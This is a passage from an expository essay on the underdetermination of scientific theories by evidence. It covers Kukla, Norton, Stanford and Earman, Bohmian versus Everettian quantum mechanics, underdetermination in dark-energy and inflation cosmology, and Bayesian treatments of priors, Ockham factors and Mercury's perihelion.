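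Deutsch's principle leads to the same advice. The value of v is like the magic seed in the Persephone story, since any other value would do as well, so advocating one would be arbitrary. But all the versions share the laws of motion and gravity, which the example gives no reason to doubt.

The philosopher André Kukla argued that showing every theory has a rival requires a recipe that works on any theory. A few examples from physics would not be enough. His paper *Does every theory have empirically equivalent rivals?* (1996) discusses several such recipes. For any theory T, one rival states that everything T implies about observable things is true, but that T is false. Another states that the world behaves as T predicts whenever someone is observing it, and in some incompatible way when nobody is. In a more elaborate rival, powerful beings have built an exact copy of our universe, which depends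 on a machine that they occasionally switch off for repairs.

Kyle Stanford replies that these are versions of an old sceptical worry. René Descartes imagined a demon that gives us all our experiences even though there are no rocks or trees. If such stories are a reason to doubt that electrons exist, they are an equally good reason to doubt that there is a chair in the next room, so they pose no special problem for science. Tulodziecki describes the result as a trade-off, because a recipe that works on every theory threatens all knowledge, while an example that threatens scientific knowledge in particular covers only one theory or a few.

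This makes the recipes less important but doesn't refute them. A more direct objection is that the rivals they produce explain badly. Stating that T's predictions are true and T is false doesn't explain why the predictions are true. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) compares such rivals to the claim that the world began in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils. A defender of that claim has to calculate which fossils an ancient Earth would have left behind, and then deny that there was an ancient Earth. Norton calls this "gratuitous impoverishment", because the rival's predictions depend on the structure of the original theory, but its defender refuses to believe in that structure. Norton adds that nothing in the rocks points to 4004 BC rather than 8008 BC or last Tuesday, which is very close to Deutsch's complaint about the myths.

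Norton also thinks it obvious that fossils are stronger evidence for an old Earth than for a recent one with fossils built in. But on the probabilistic account of evidence, as Norton says in the same paper, no observation can shift belief between two hypotheses that have the same observable consequences. Anyone who accepts that account needs a reason other than the fossils to prefer an old Earth.

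### Ties that lapse as science changes

In 1991, Larry Laudan and the philosopher Jarrett Leplin argued that even a true claim of empirical equivalence may not stay true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their three premises. What people can observe changes as they invent new instruments and methods. A theory yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists revise those assumptions over time. So philosophers can call two theories equivalent only relative to the instruments and assumptions of the day.

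The dispute over atoms shows how new observations can separate rival theories. Thermodynamics describes heat without mentioning atoms, while the kinetic theory explains it as the motion of molecules. The two were never strictly equivalent, because the kinetic theory allows a minute chance that a kettle placed on a fire will freeze, but this difference seemed far too small to matter or to test. Norton points out that physicists did find ways to tell the theories apart when they looked at other phenomena. In 1905, Einstein used the kinetic theory to calculate how far tiny particles suspended in water should wander as molecules strike them. Measurements of that wandering then gave the size of the molecules, and *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* describes the result as indirect but compelling evidence that molecules exist.

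A change of auxiliary assumptions could have broken van Fraassen's tie too. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels at a fixed speed through a medium, the ether. If we add to Newton's laws the assumption that the ether is at absolute rest, different values of v imply different speeds of light relative to the Earth, and an experiment on light could in principle separate them. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether and did not find it. Physicists eventually gave up absolute rest, so there is no longer any reason to think that v has a value, and the tie did not last in the form van Fraassen presented.

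Defenders of the thesis can apply it to a total system of beliefs, which already includes all the auxiliary assumptions, so nothing outside the system is left to change. Or they can accept that particular rivals stop being equivalent and claim only that every theory has *some* equivalent rival at any given time, though perhaps not always the same one.

Both answers avoid the objection, but each raises a new problem. The first concerns total systems of belief, and nobody has ever written one down, let alone two that make all the same predictions, so van Fraassen's example no longer illustrates the thesis. Making all the same predictions is also a stricter demand than it sounds. According to *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, two theories that share every observable consequence must also agree on many clearly theoretical claims. The second answer needs a steady supply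 of new rivals, which only recipes like Kukla's provide.

### Two theories, or one theory written twice?

Norton also argues against the examples from physics. Nobody can list all of a theory's observable consequences, so a proof that two theories have the same ones needs a manageable description of them, which has to use the theories' central concepts. If the proof is short enough for a journal article, the concepts of one theory probably correspond closely to those of the other.

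If the match is complete, we can translate each theory into the other without loss, and they look like two notations for the same thing. If one theory has extra structure, that structure may correspond to nothing in the world, since the other theory makes all the same predictions without it. Norton concludes that in both cases we cannot rule out that the "rivals" are one theory in two formulations. Defenders of the thesis therefore face a dilemma. If they can easily prove that two theories make the same predictions, the theories may not be rivals, but without a proof they have no example.

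In the 1920s, physicists showed that Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics and Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics were equivalent, which is a case of complete translation. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether is a case of extra structure. It makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity about slow clocks and shrunken rods, but adds an ether with a true state of rest, which no measurement can identify. Lorentz kept believing in the ether long after 1905, and nothing in logic or observation forced him to stop, but most physicists decided that it was superfluous.

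An older example comes from geometry. Suppose surveyors use light rays to measure a triangle between three mountaintops and find that its angles add up to 180 degrees. They could conclude that space is flat or, as Henri Poincaré pointed out, that space is curved and a force disturbs the light just enough to hide the curvature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* explains that Poincaré thought no fact could make one answer right, so the choice was a matter of convention. Norton reports that philosophers on both sides of the later debate also treated such pairs as two descriptions of the same facts.

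Gravity is a harder test. In Newton's theory, a falling body accelerates because a force pulls it away from the straight path it would otherwise follow. In one dimension the law is

x″ = −dφ/dx,

where x″ is the body's acceleration and φ is the gravitational potential, which depends on where the surrounding masses are. The mass of the falling body does not appear, because gravity accelerates all bodies equally. In the 1920s, the mathematician Élie Cartan showed that one can therefore treat gravity as a feature of spacetime instead of a force. We move everything to one side,

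x″ + dφ/dx = 0,

and read the result as the equation for the straightest possible path through a curved spacetime. The term dφ/dx now describes how the straightest paths bend at each point. The body follows the same orbit as before, but no force acts on it.

The philosopher John Earman regards these as two different theories, because one has a gravitational force where the other has curvature. Norton thinks that Newton's version has superfluous structure, a fact about how bodies would move if there were no gravity. A variation on van Fraassen's example supports Norton. If an extra gravitational field, the same everywhere, accelerated the whole universe in one direction, all the distances between bodies would change just as they do without it, so nobody could detect it. The universes with and without this field are different in Newton's version but the same in Cartan's. If a Newtonian should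 drop the undetectable velocity of the universe, it seems equally sensible to drop its undetectable acceleration, and that leads to Cartan's version or something very like it.

### One world or many

Quantum physics offers a pair that is more difficult to merge. In 1952, the physicist David Bohm proposed that particles always have definite positions and that the wave function, the central mathematical object of quantum theory, guides their motion. For a single particle without spin, the rule is

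dQ/dt = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ).

Here Q is the particle's position, m its mass, ψ the wave function at that position and ħ a constant of nature. ∇ψ is the rate at which ψ changes from place to place, and Im takes the imaginary part of a complex number. Ordinary quantum theory gives the probability of finding the particle at each place as |ψ|². If the probability has this value at one moment, the rule ensures that it always does, so Bohmian mechanics predicts the same results as ordinary quantum theory.

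Norton compares Bohm's theory with the textbook version, in which a measurement makes the wave function collapse. The two are not strictly equivalent, because the uncollapsed part of Bohm's wave function could in principle have some extremely improbable effect. This difference disappears if we compare Bohm's theory with Everett's, in which all the possible results of a measurement occur, because neither has a collapse. Both contain the same wave function obeying the same equation, and Bohm's adds the particle positions.

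Norton's reasoning gives us grounds to suspect that those positions are superfluous. Deutsch and other supporters of Everett agree. They argue that Bohm's wave function still contains all the branches in Everett's theory, and that the positions merely mark one of them as special. Bohm's supporters answer that the positions are essential because measurement results consist of them. Without them, every result occurs, and one has to explain what it means to call some more probable than others.

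Norton's dilemma seems to fail here. Newton's theory explains just as much without the velocity of the universe, but deleting the positions from Bohm's theory replaces a world in which each measurement has one result with a world in which it has all of them. Those can hardly be two formulations of the same claim. Norton's argument does not strictly require that they are, since he says only that we cannot rule it out, and he takes no side on Bohm. But this pair looks like a real tie in predictions between real rivals. As with collapse theories, the two sides can still disagree about which theory explains the results better. The tie also depends on the auxiliary assumption that positions are distributed according to |ψ|², and a Bohmian who gave that up would predict different results.

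### The shape of the universe and its fate

Earman's other example is that general relativity allows universes that look alike in every region anyone could observe but differ in overall shape. For instance, space might be infinite, or it might be finite and closed on itself, so that a traveller who went far enough in one direction would return to the start. If that round trip is long enough and the universe expands fast enough, light will never complete it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even ideal observers who lived for ever could not distinguish some of these universes.

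An infinite space and a finite one are plainly different things rather than one thing described in two ways, so this example also escapes Norton's dilemma. Norton admits he is less sure what to make of it, but objects that it is contrived because it assumes we can learn about a region only by receiving light from it, whereas cosmologists routinely use theory to draw conclusions about regions they cannot see. Cosmologists do reason this way, but the theory they use includes assumptions about what the unseen regions are like, and those assumptions are part of what is in question. A more important limitation of the example is that both universes obey general relativity, so the tie concerns which universe we live in and gives no reason to doubt Einstein's equations.

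Earman suspects that "only a lack of imagination on our part" keeps us from finding cases like his two everywhere. *Earman on Underdetermination and Empirical Indistinguishability* (Douven and Horsten, 1998) describes how he distinguishes three senses in which theories can be indistinguishable and uses the results to defend a form of anti-realism, the family of views that doubt scientific claims about unobservable things. Most philosophers of science resist generalising from his cases. The convincing examples come from one highly mathematical part of science, and it is unclear how much we can infer from them about, say, geology or medicine. Philip Kitcher's answer is to ask for the rival explanation before deciding whether it is serious enough to worry about.

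Cosmologists can now meet that request many times over, though the rival theories are not exactly equivalent. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* takes up an idea of the philosopher Brian Pitts, who compares a theory in which some particle has exactly zero mass with a family of theories in which it has a small mass m. A sensitive enough experiment can rule out any particular value of m. But if the mass really is zero, no experiment can rule out the whole family, because some values of m will always be too small to detect. The theories' predictions can be as close as one likes, but they still differ, so these cannot be two formulations of one theory, and Norton's objection does not apply.

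The paper finds a similar situation in theories of dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio w of its pressure to its energy density, and usually fit the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to its present size. So w₀ is the value today and wₐ measures how it changes. For a cosmological constant, an energy that never thins out as space expands, w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Recent results from DESI, a large survey of galaxies, favour a changing w with a statistical significance of about four standard deviations. If this holds up, it will eliminate the cosmological constant. But it will not single out one of the many theories in which the energy comes from a field that slowly changes its value, and if it does not hold up, those theories can imitate a constant as closely as necessary.

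Two of these theories show what is at stake. In each, the field starts near the top of a hill of potential energy and slowly rolls down. With suitable units, and with θ for the distance the field has rolled, a simple "hilltop" model has the potential energy

V = 2 − θ²/2,

while a model based on a type of particle known as a pseudo-Nambu-Goldstone boson has

V = 1 + cos θ.

At θ = 0.2 the values are 1.98000 and 1.98007, a difference of about 0.003%. Since dark energy has behaved almost like a constant so far, the field can have moved only a short way, and the two models are practically indistinguishable. At θ = π, however, the second potential is zero and the first is about −2.9. The negative energy in the hilltop model eventually makes the universe collapse, while in the other model the acceleration ends without a collapse.

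Theories of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, face the same difficulty. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* reports that a standard catalogue contained 118 models of inflation in 2014 and 283 ten years later, many of them still viable, and that theorists can now generate new ones automatically. Observers can test these models only against a handful of numbers describing the first irregularities in the universe. The paper compares this to the study of atoms, where physicists worked out the size of molecules from the way particles wander in water but could never have discovered their inner structure that way. They learned about that from spectroscopy, which gave them a detailed pattern of lines for each substance. Cosmology has no equivalent of spectroscopy for inflation or dark energy, and the energies and distances make one hard to imagine.

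In the 1950s, cosmologists faced what looked like a worse tie, between the Big Bang and a Steady State universe that has always looked the same. Within about a decade, counts of distant radio sources, the discovery of faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, and the measured abundance of helium all counted against the Steady State. But those two theories disagreed about things a new telescope could detect. The present models agree about nearly everything we can observe, so it seems reasonable to call their tie "permanent", provided that means permanent for observers with our kind of access to the universe. An observer who could wait until the field had rolled far enough would find out which model was right.

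*Navigating permanent underdetermination* considers three responses to the question of what a cosmologist should believe in the meantime. One is to find a reason other than fit to favour a single model. The Higgs field is the strongest candidate for what drove inflation, because particle physicists already know that it exists. A version of Higgs inflation predicts gravitational waves of a particular strength, and the paper argues that if future experiments detected them, other models would no longer be serious competitors. Another response is to build a more general theory that includes all the models as special cases. The general theory of inflation is a useful tool, but it does not replace the models because it does not cover how inflation ended and filled the universe with matter.

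The third response is to keep only what the models have in common. Near the top of the hill, a great many dark-energy models reduce to the same formula,

V = V₀ ± ½m²φ²,

where φ is the field and V₀ and m are constants to be measured. A cosmologist can accept this formula and suspend judgement about the rest, much as a Newtonian can drop the velocity of the universe. The difference is that the rest now includes whether the universe will collapse, which is hardly an idle detail. Even so, this is the closest that current science comes to Deutsch's myths. Theorists can produce many variants at will, the data do not separate them, and someone who insisted on the hilltop model because it fits the data would have no answer to a colleague who said the same of its rival.

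### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford rejects the general arguments for empirically equivalent rivals, but he argues that scientists have a different reason to worry. It would be enough if, whenever scientists had to decide whether to believe a theory, the evidence *so far* supported some very different theory equally well, even if other possible evidence would distinguish the two. Later evidence would break each tie, but scientists would always face another. They might not know it, because the rival could be a theory that nobody has yet conceived. John Stuart Mill raised the same possibility in the nineteenth century, when he wrote that there are probably a thousand possible hypotheses that our minds are unfitted to conceive.

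Stanford's evidence for this is historical, and he calls the argument a "new induction". Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to the theories of the twentieth century. At each stage, he argues, the evidence that supported the accepted theory also supported the later ones that nobody had yet thought of. For example, when Le Verrier proposed the planet Vulcan in 1859 to explain a shift in Mercury's orbit, the shift was already evidence for general relativity, which did not exist for another 56 years.

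Much of Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) deals with theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same part in the child. Stanford argues that it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might both develop from the same inherited material. This matters because a scientist who has considered an alternative and found it inadequate is in a much better position than one who has never thought of it.

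The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists half a dozen critics of the argument. Michael Devitt has stressed that scientific methods improve, so earlier scientists' failures of imagination may be a poor guide to those of scientists now. This objection has some merit, since there are far more scientists than in Darwin's day, with much better instruments, and many are eager to overthrow an accepted theory. But better instruments help people test the theories they have thought of, and it is less clear that they help anyone think of new ones.

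Anjan Chakravartty replied in 2008 that the argument threatens only people who believe theories wholesale. One can instead believe only the parts of a theory that its successes depend on, which later theories tend to preserve. Newton's law of gravity, for example, survives as an excellent approximation to general relativity for weak fields and slow bodies. But it is hard to identify those parts in advance, and many nineteenth-century physicists would have included the ether, which later physics abandoned.

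Stanford concedes that history can provide only fallible evidence, and his argument does not show which present theories have unconceived rivals. His argument also concerns belief more than advocacy in Deutsch's sense. An astronomer in 1910 who defended Newton's law of gravity against Hall's altered exponent had good reasons to prefer it, and general relativity had not yet been proposed.

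## What does probability theory say when two theories fit the evidence equally well?

A theorem by the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, published in 1763 after his death, relates the probability of a theory after new evidence to its probability before. Bayesians are philosophers and statisticians who use the theorem to work out how far evidence supports a theory. For them, a probability measures how confident a reasonable person should be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Deutsch rejects this framework, but it lets us calculate what follows when two theories fit the evidence equally well.

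Suppose that A and B are incompatible theories and E is some evidence. The probability that A and E are both true is P(E | A) × P(A), where P(A) is the prior probability of A and P(E | A) is the likelihood, the probability that A gives to the evidence. It is also P(A | E) × P(E), where P(A | E) is the posterior probability of A, meaning its probability once we count the evidence. Setting the two equal gives P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E). If we do the same for B and divide one result by the other, P(E) cancels, and we are left with Bayes' rule in odds form:

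P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* emphasises that the evidence affects this comparison only through the ratio of likelihoods. If A and B make the evidence equally probable, that ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thought A three times as probable as B before seeing the evidence should still think so, and someone who was undecided should still be undecided.

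When two theories tie in this way, the evidence gives no reason to prefer either, but the priors may. A Bayesian who takes "accounting for the phenomenon" to mean likelihood will therefore reject the second premise of Deutsch's argument, that nothing else could be a reason for preferring one variant. Bayesians need a reason beyond likelihood because anyone can invent theories that entail all the evidence so far, just as endless curves pass through the same three points. The entry calls most of these theories "laughably implausible", but their likelihoods are perfect, so only a low prior can count against them.

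### Where priors come from

People can sometimes get a prior by counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an HIV test that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. If 10% of the patient's risk group has the virus, a positive result means a 69% chance of infection. If only 0.1% has it, the same result means a 2% chance. The difference is not arbitrary, because it comes from how common the virus is in each group. But we can't get a prior for Einstein's equations this way, because we can't count the universes in which they hold.

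One suggestion for such cases is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence to choose between them. But those probabilities depend on how we divide the possibilities. Four baskets of apples and oranges fit the shopper's ten-dollar bill, so each should get a probability of 1/4. Only one of them, with four oranges and two apples, contains more oranges than apples. If we instead divide the possibilities into just two, more oranges or more apples, that same basket gets 1/2.

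In that example we might insist on the finer division, but a continuous quantity has no finest division. Van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If we are indifferent about the length of the edge, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. Such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so indifference about area gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so indifference about volume gives 1/8. Someone who knows nothing about the edges is equally ignorant of the areas and volumes. According to Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors*, there is no consensus on how to resolve these contradictions.

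The same difficulty affects Deutsch's myths. Giving equal probability to the version with a magic seed and the version with a magic ring seems harmless. But if we give the theory that the Earth's axis is tilted the same probability as each of a thousand versions of the myth, the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the gods, and their supporters could raise those odds by making up more versions. If we instead split the probability evenly between the gods and the tilt, and then evenly among the versions, each version gets 1/2,000.

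A Bayesian cannot be indifferent between all the theories on an infinite list. One such list is the curves x + kx(x − 1)(x − 2), where k is any whole number. If every curve had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough of them would add up to more than 1. The curves cannot all have probability 0 either, because under the standard rules of probability the whole list would then have probability 0. So a Bayesian has to favour some of the curves, though the rules don't determine which.

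The economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to base indifference on logical form by giving equal priors to hypotheses with the same grammatical structure. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the standard objection. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same form and fit every emerald seen so far, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally plausible.

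Subjective Bayesians think people may start from any prior probabilities that obey the mathematical rules, so one person could favour the seed and another the ring without either making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter, saying that scientists should support their priors with arguments and that it would be unscientific to dismiss a colleague's hypothesis as a matter of personal opinion. Those arguments rarely yield an exact number, but the rule still works with a range. If someone initially thinks A is between 2 and 10 times as plausible as B, and the evidence favours B by 1,000 to 1, then B ends up between 100 and 500 times as probable as A.

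In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on the length of a theory's description. We write each theory as a computer program that generates its predictions, and give a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the prior. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights never add up to more than 1, even for infinitely many programs. Asaph Hall's law of gravity, with its exponent of 2.00000016, needs eight decimal places that Newton's does not. Those digits take about 27 bits, so Hall's law would start with roughly a hundred-millionth of the prior of Newton's. The seed and the ring would remain tied, since their stories are about equally long.

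Solomonoff's prior depends on the programming language. A language with a one-symbol command for Demeter would make her myth very short. A program that translates between two languages limits how much a theory's length can differ between them, but if the translator is 1,000 bits long, the odds between two theories could still change by a factor of 2^1000. That could easily outweigh the evidence from a single experiment.

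### Fitting the evidence afterwards

Two theories can both fit the evidence without making it equally probable. Suppose that an experiment has 100 possible outcomes. A rigid theory R predicts outcome 37 and no other. A flexible theory F has a dial with 100 settings, all equally likely as far as anyone knows, and each setting predicts a different outcome. The experiment gives 37. Both theories fit, because one of F's settings predicts 37. But R gave this outcome a probability of 1, while F gave it

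P(37 | F) = (1/100 × 1) + (99/100 × 0) = 1/100.

The evidence therefore favours R by 100 to 1. If the theories started out equally probable, R now has a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99.

The final odds stay the same if a defender of F specifies the dial setting we now know. F with this setting predicts 37 as firmly as R does, but it began with only a hundredth of F's prior probability, so the factor of 100 appears in the prior instead of the likelihood.

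R also needs a high enough prior probability. Suppose someone waits for the result and then announces a "rigid" theory that predicts 37, but would have announced a different one if the result had been 52. There are 100 such theories. Unless there is some reason besides the result to favor the one that predicts 37, it should get only a hundredth of the probability they share, and its advantage over F disappears.

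Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* describes the general form of this penalty for theories with an adjustable number. We multiply the theory's best fit to the data by a factor that is roughly the range of values the data permit divided by the range that seemed possible beforehand. Statisticians often call this an Ockham factor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. It is 1/100 for the dial, but it would be 1/2 if other evidence had already narrowed the dial to two settings.

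The penalty can also build up gradually. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, imagine a friend known for pranks who tosses a coin to decide who does a chore. A run of heads is compatible with both a fair coin and a two-headed one, but each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so five in a row favour a two-headed coin by 32 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to Deutsch's theories D, which predicts the result a₁ every time, and E, which allows other results. If E gives a₁ a probability of 1/2 in each trial, two a₁ results favour D by 4 to 1 and fifty favour it by about 10¹⁵ to 1, which is why a long run counts so much more than a short one. But Deutsch gives E no probabilities, so a Bayesian has to supply them, and different probabilities would give different odds.

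### Mercury's orbit as a test of flexibility

Jefferys and Berger apply the same reasoning to Mercury. Vulcan, the ring of dust and Hall's exponent all involved a quantity that astronomers could adjust to match the unexplained shift in the planet's perihelion, while Einstein's theory had nothing to adjust. Their data come from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. Poor put the unexplained shift at 41.6 arcseconds per century, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of 2.0, and gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

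If measurement errors follow a bell curve, Einstein's theory gives an observation of 41.6 arcseconds a probability density (a probability per arcsecond) of about 0.16. The density under an adjustable Newtonian theory depends on how large a shift its supporters should have expected before seeing the data. Jefferys and Berger assume that small shifts were more believable than large ones, and that forward and backward shifts were equally likely, so they use a bell curve centred on zero. They set its standard deviation at about 50 arcseconds because whatever moved Mercury's perihelion by 100 arcseconds would also have noticeably disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars. This spreads the probability over such a wide range that the density at 41.6 is only 0.0056. The evidence therefore favours Einstein's theory by a factor of 28.6, the ratio of the two densities.

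The choice of 50 looks arbitrary but makes little difference. The factor is at least 27.76 whatever the width of the bell curve, and at least 15 for any other symmetrical distribution that declines on either side of zero.

The assumption of symmetry is more questionable. A planet inside Mercury's orbit in roughly the same plane could only have moved the perihelion forward. If we restrict the bell curve to forward shifts, its height at 41.6 doubles and the factor drops to about 14. If Newtonians had had an independent reason to expect a shift of about 42, the factor would have been close to 1, but nobody had such a reason.

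Anyone using these figures still has to multiply them by the prior odds. If this had been the only evidence, an astronomer who initially thought Einstein's theory 100 times less plausible than a repaired version of Newton's would still have favoured the repaired version by about 3.5 to 1.

Astronomers had known of the shift long before Einstein explained it. If they were already certain of it, then by Bayes' rule, taken literally, it could not raise their confidence in his theory. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A common answer is to ask how probable each theory makes the observation for someone who does not yet know it. Jefferys and Berger reason this way when they choose the bell curve.

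The penalty for flexibility also gives a reason to prefer an old Earth to Norton's world that began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. A recent creation could have included any fossils at all, or none, so the version with exactly the fossils of an old Earth starts with only a tiny share of whatever probability we give to a recent creation. This argument depends on spreading that probability widely across the possible versions. The penalty would not apply for someone who was sure from the start that a creator would imitate an old Earth.

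### Who gets the blame for a failed prediction

Bayes' rule also gives an answer to Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame when a prediction fails. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, explains a formula due to the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let T be a theory, a an auxiliary assumption, and d an observation that contradicts the two together. If d affects T only by ruling out this combination, then

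P(T | d) = P(T) × [1 − P(a | T)] / [1 − P(a | T) × P(T)].

Suppose the theory T has a prior of 0.9, the assumption a has a prior of 0.5, and neither affects the probability of the other. After the failed prediction, the theory falls only to 0.82, while the assumption falls to 0.09. If the assumption had started at 0.95, it would fall to 0.66 and the theory to 0.31.

The numbers are invented, but they fit the two episodes in astronomy quite well. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers had little reason to be sure they knew all the outer planets, so it was sensible to blame that assumption. By the early twentieth century, they had searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it, so it was much harder to blame an unseen planet for Mercury's motion.

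The formula assumes that every other combination of theory and assumption makes the observation certain. This overstates how well a repair like Vulcan predicts the observation, because Vulcan's mass could have had many values. Since one can also choose priors afterwards to justify whatever the historical outcome was, the calculation shows only that astronomers could reasonably have blamed different assumptions in the two cases.

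### Ten versions of one theory

Suppose a theory C has ten incompatible versions with equal priors that make the same predictions about the evidence. C is true if any one of them is, so its probability is the sum of theirs. If C starts at 0.5, each version starts at 0.05. Now suppose someone observes something nine times as probable if C is true as if it is false. The odds on C go from even to 9 to 1, so its probability rises to 0.9 and each version's rises to 0.09.

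C is now very credible, although each of its versions is probably false. The observation still supports every version, because it has nearly doubled the probability of each. We can therefore have evidence for a version without having a reason to prefer it to the others.

Comparing theories one pair at a time can also mislead. If a single rival has the remaining probability, 0.1, it is more probable than any one version of C, even though C as a whole is nine times as probable as the rival. Similarly, a cosmologist can be confident that dark energy comes from a slowly rolling field and still doubt every detailed model of that field.

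This calculation and the one with the dial distinguish two problems with the Persephone story. The seed and the ring versions predict the same winters, so having both divides the probability of "the gods cause winter" between them without lowering it. Stories in which Demeter brings winter every week, or never, do count against the general claim, because they predict different observations, and the probability the claim gives to observations is spread over all the seasons the gods might have chosen.

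The ten versions need not have equal priors. If one of them started with half of C's probability, it would end at 0.45, and a Bayesian would have a reason to prefer it. Kyle Stanford warns that there may also be versions or rivals nobody has thought of. Bayesians can set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this hypothesis has no clear likelihood. We can still calculate the odds between two listed theories, but the probability of either is much less certain.

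### When evidence overcomes different priors

If priors are partly personal, scientists might never agree. Bayesians reply with theorems about what happens as evidence accumulates, such as the Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose one theory is true and a rival gives different probabilities to the results of some experiment. If people keep repeating the experiment, the likelihood of the rival divided by that of the true theory will very probably approach zero. The prior odds will eventually make no practical difference, unless they ruled out the true theory completely.

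The entry's example is a bent coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. This result is about 18,000 times as probable if the chance of heads is 3/4 as if the coin is fair. Someone who began by favouring the fair coin by 100 to 1 now favours the biased coin by about 180 to 1. Someone who began with the opposite odds now favours the biased coin by about 1.8 million to 1. They still disagree about the odds, but both would bet heavily on the biased coin.

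Convergence can be slow when predictions differ only slightly. If two theories' predictions differ by a hundredth of a measurement's typical error, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 92,000 independent measurements on average. Cosmologists comparing models of inflation have only one universe to measure, so a theorem about endless repetition helps them little.

Theorems of this kind also guarantee convergence only with probability one, which leaves room for exceptions. Belot (2013) considers someone who sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to decide whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number. For any Bayesian, infinitely many strings would prevent convergence to the truth. Bayesians can be certain that they will converge only because their own priors give such strings a total probability of zero.

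The theorems do not apply to theories that no evidence separates. Douven and Horsten describe a result of Earman's about methods that use a finite amount of evidence to pick one of several theories. A method is reliable if it eventually settles on the true theory, whichever one that is. Earman proved that, if the language for describing evidence is rich enough, no method is reliable for theories about unobservable things when those theories have the same observable consequences. There will be two possible worlds with the same evidence but different true theories. Any method must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

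Earman also wanted to show that claims about observable things fare better. Douven and Horsten object that he counted a much wider range of statements as evidence in the theorem than in the example he compared it with, though they think a revised version of the contrast can be defended. Their objection does not restore convergence, because any two worlds that agree on this wider range of evidence also agree on the narrower evidence that people can collect.

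The likelihood ratio for strictly equivalent theories is 1 for every observation, so Bayes' rule never changes their odds. Suppose Everett's supporters are right that his theory gives the usual probabilities for experiments. If one physicist thinks Bohm's theory is nine times as probable as Everett's, and another thinks the reverse, they will still hold those same odds after a million experiments. Both can follow Bayes' rule perfectly, so if either is unreasonable, the fault must lie in the prior.

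## Are simplicity and other virtues reasons to think a theory true?

Physicists who disagree about Bohm and Everett usually give reasons for their different priors. Everett's supporters point to the economy of his theory, and Bohm's supporters point out that his theory gives each measurement a single result. Features like these, which people use to choose between theories apart from their fit with the evidence, are called theoretical virtues. If the virtues are signs of truth, they can justify unequal priors, and Deutsch's second premise is false on its narrow reading, because fit is not the only possible reason to prefer one variant. If they only make a theory easier or more pleasant to use, they don't break the tie between the theories.

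### Shared virtues, different choices

Quine's list of virtues includes simplicity, scope, familiarity, fecundity (a theory's power to lead to new results) and changing as few beliefs as possible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He called these virtues pragmatic but still counted them as evidence. Revising our beliefs by such principles, he wrote, "at bottom, is what evidence is".

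The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1972), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, and consistent with itself and with accepted theories in related fields. Its scope should extend beyond the facts it was designed to explain. It should be simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected, and fruitful, leading to new findings. Kuhn thinks scientists share these standards but can still reasonably choose different theories, because the standards are imprecise and often conflict.

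The choice between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's shows both difficulties. Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it needed only one circle per planet, instead of Ptolemy's two, to explain the rough features of planetary motion, such as the way planets periodically appear to move backwards. But predicting where a planet would be on a given night took about as much work in either system. Kepler and Galileo cared about the simpler explanation, while astronomers who spent their days calculating had more reason to care about how much work the predictions took.

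Many astronomers around 1600 preferred Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, to Ptolemy's or Copernicus's. Carrier argues in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that such choices reveal which virtues scientists value, because the three systems were about equally accurate. Brahe's kept Copernicus's explanation of the planets' apparent backward motion and also agreed with most of the accepted physics. It was the best of the three by those two standards, but it was false. The accepted physics was mistaken too, so agreeing with it was a poor sign of truth.

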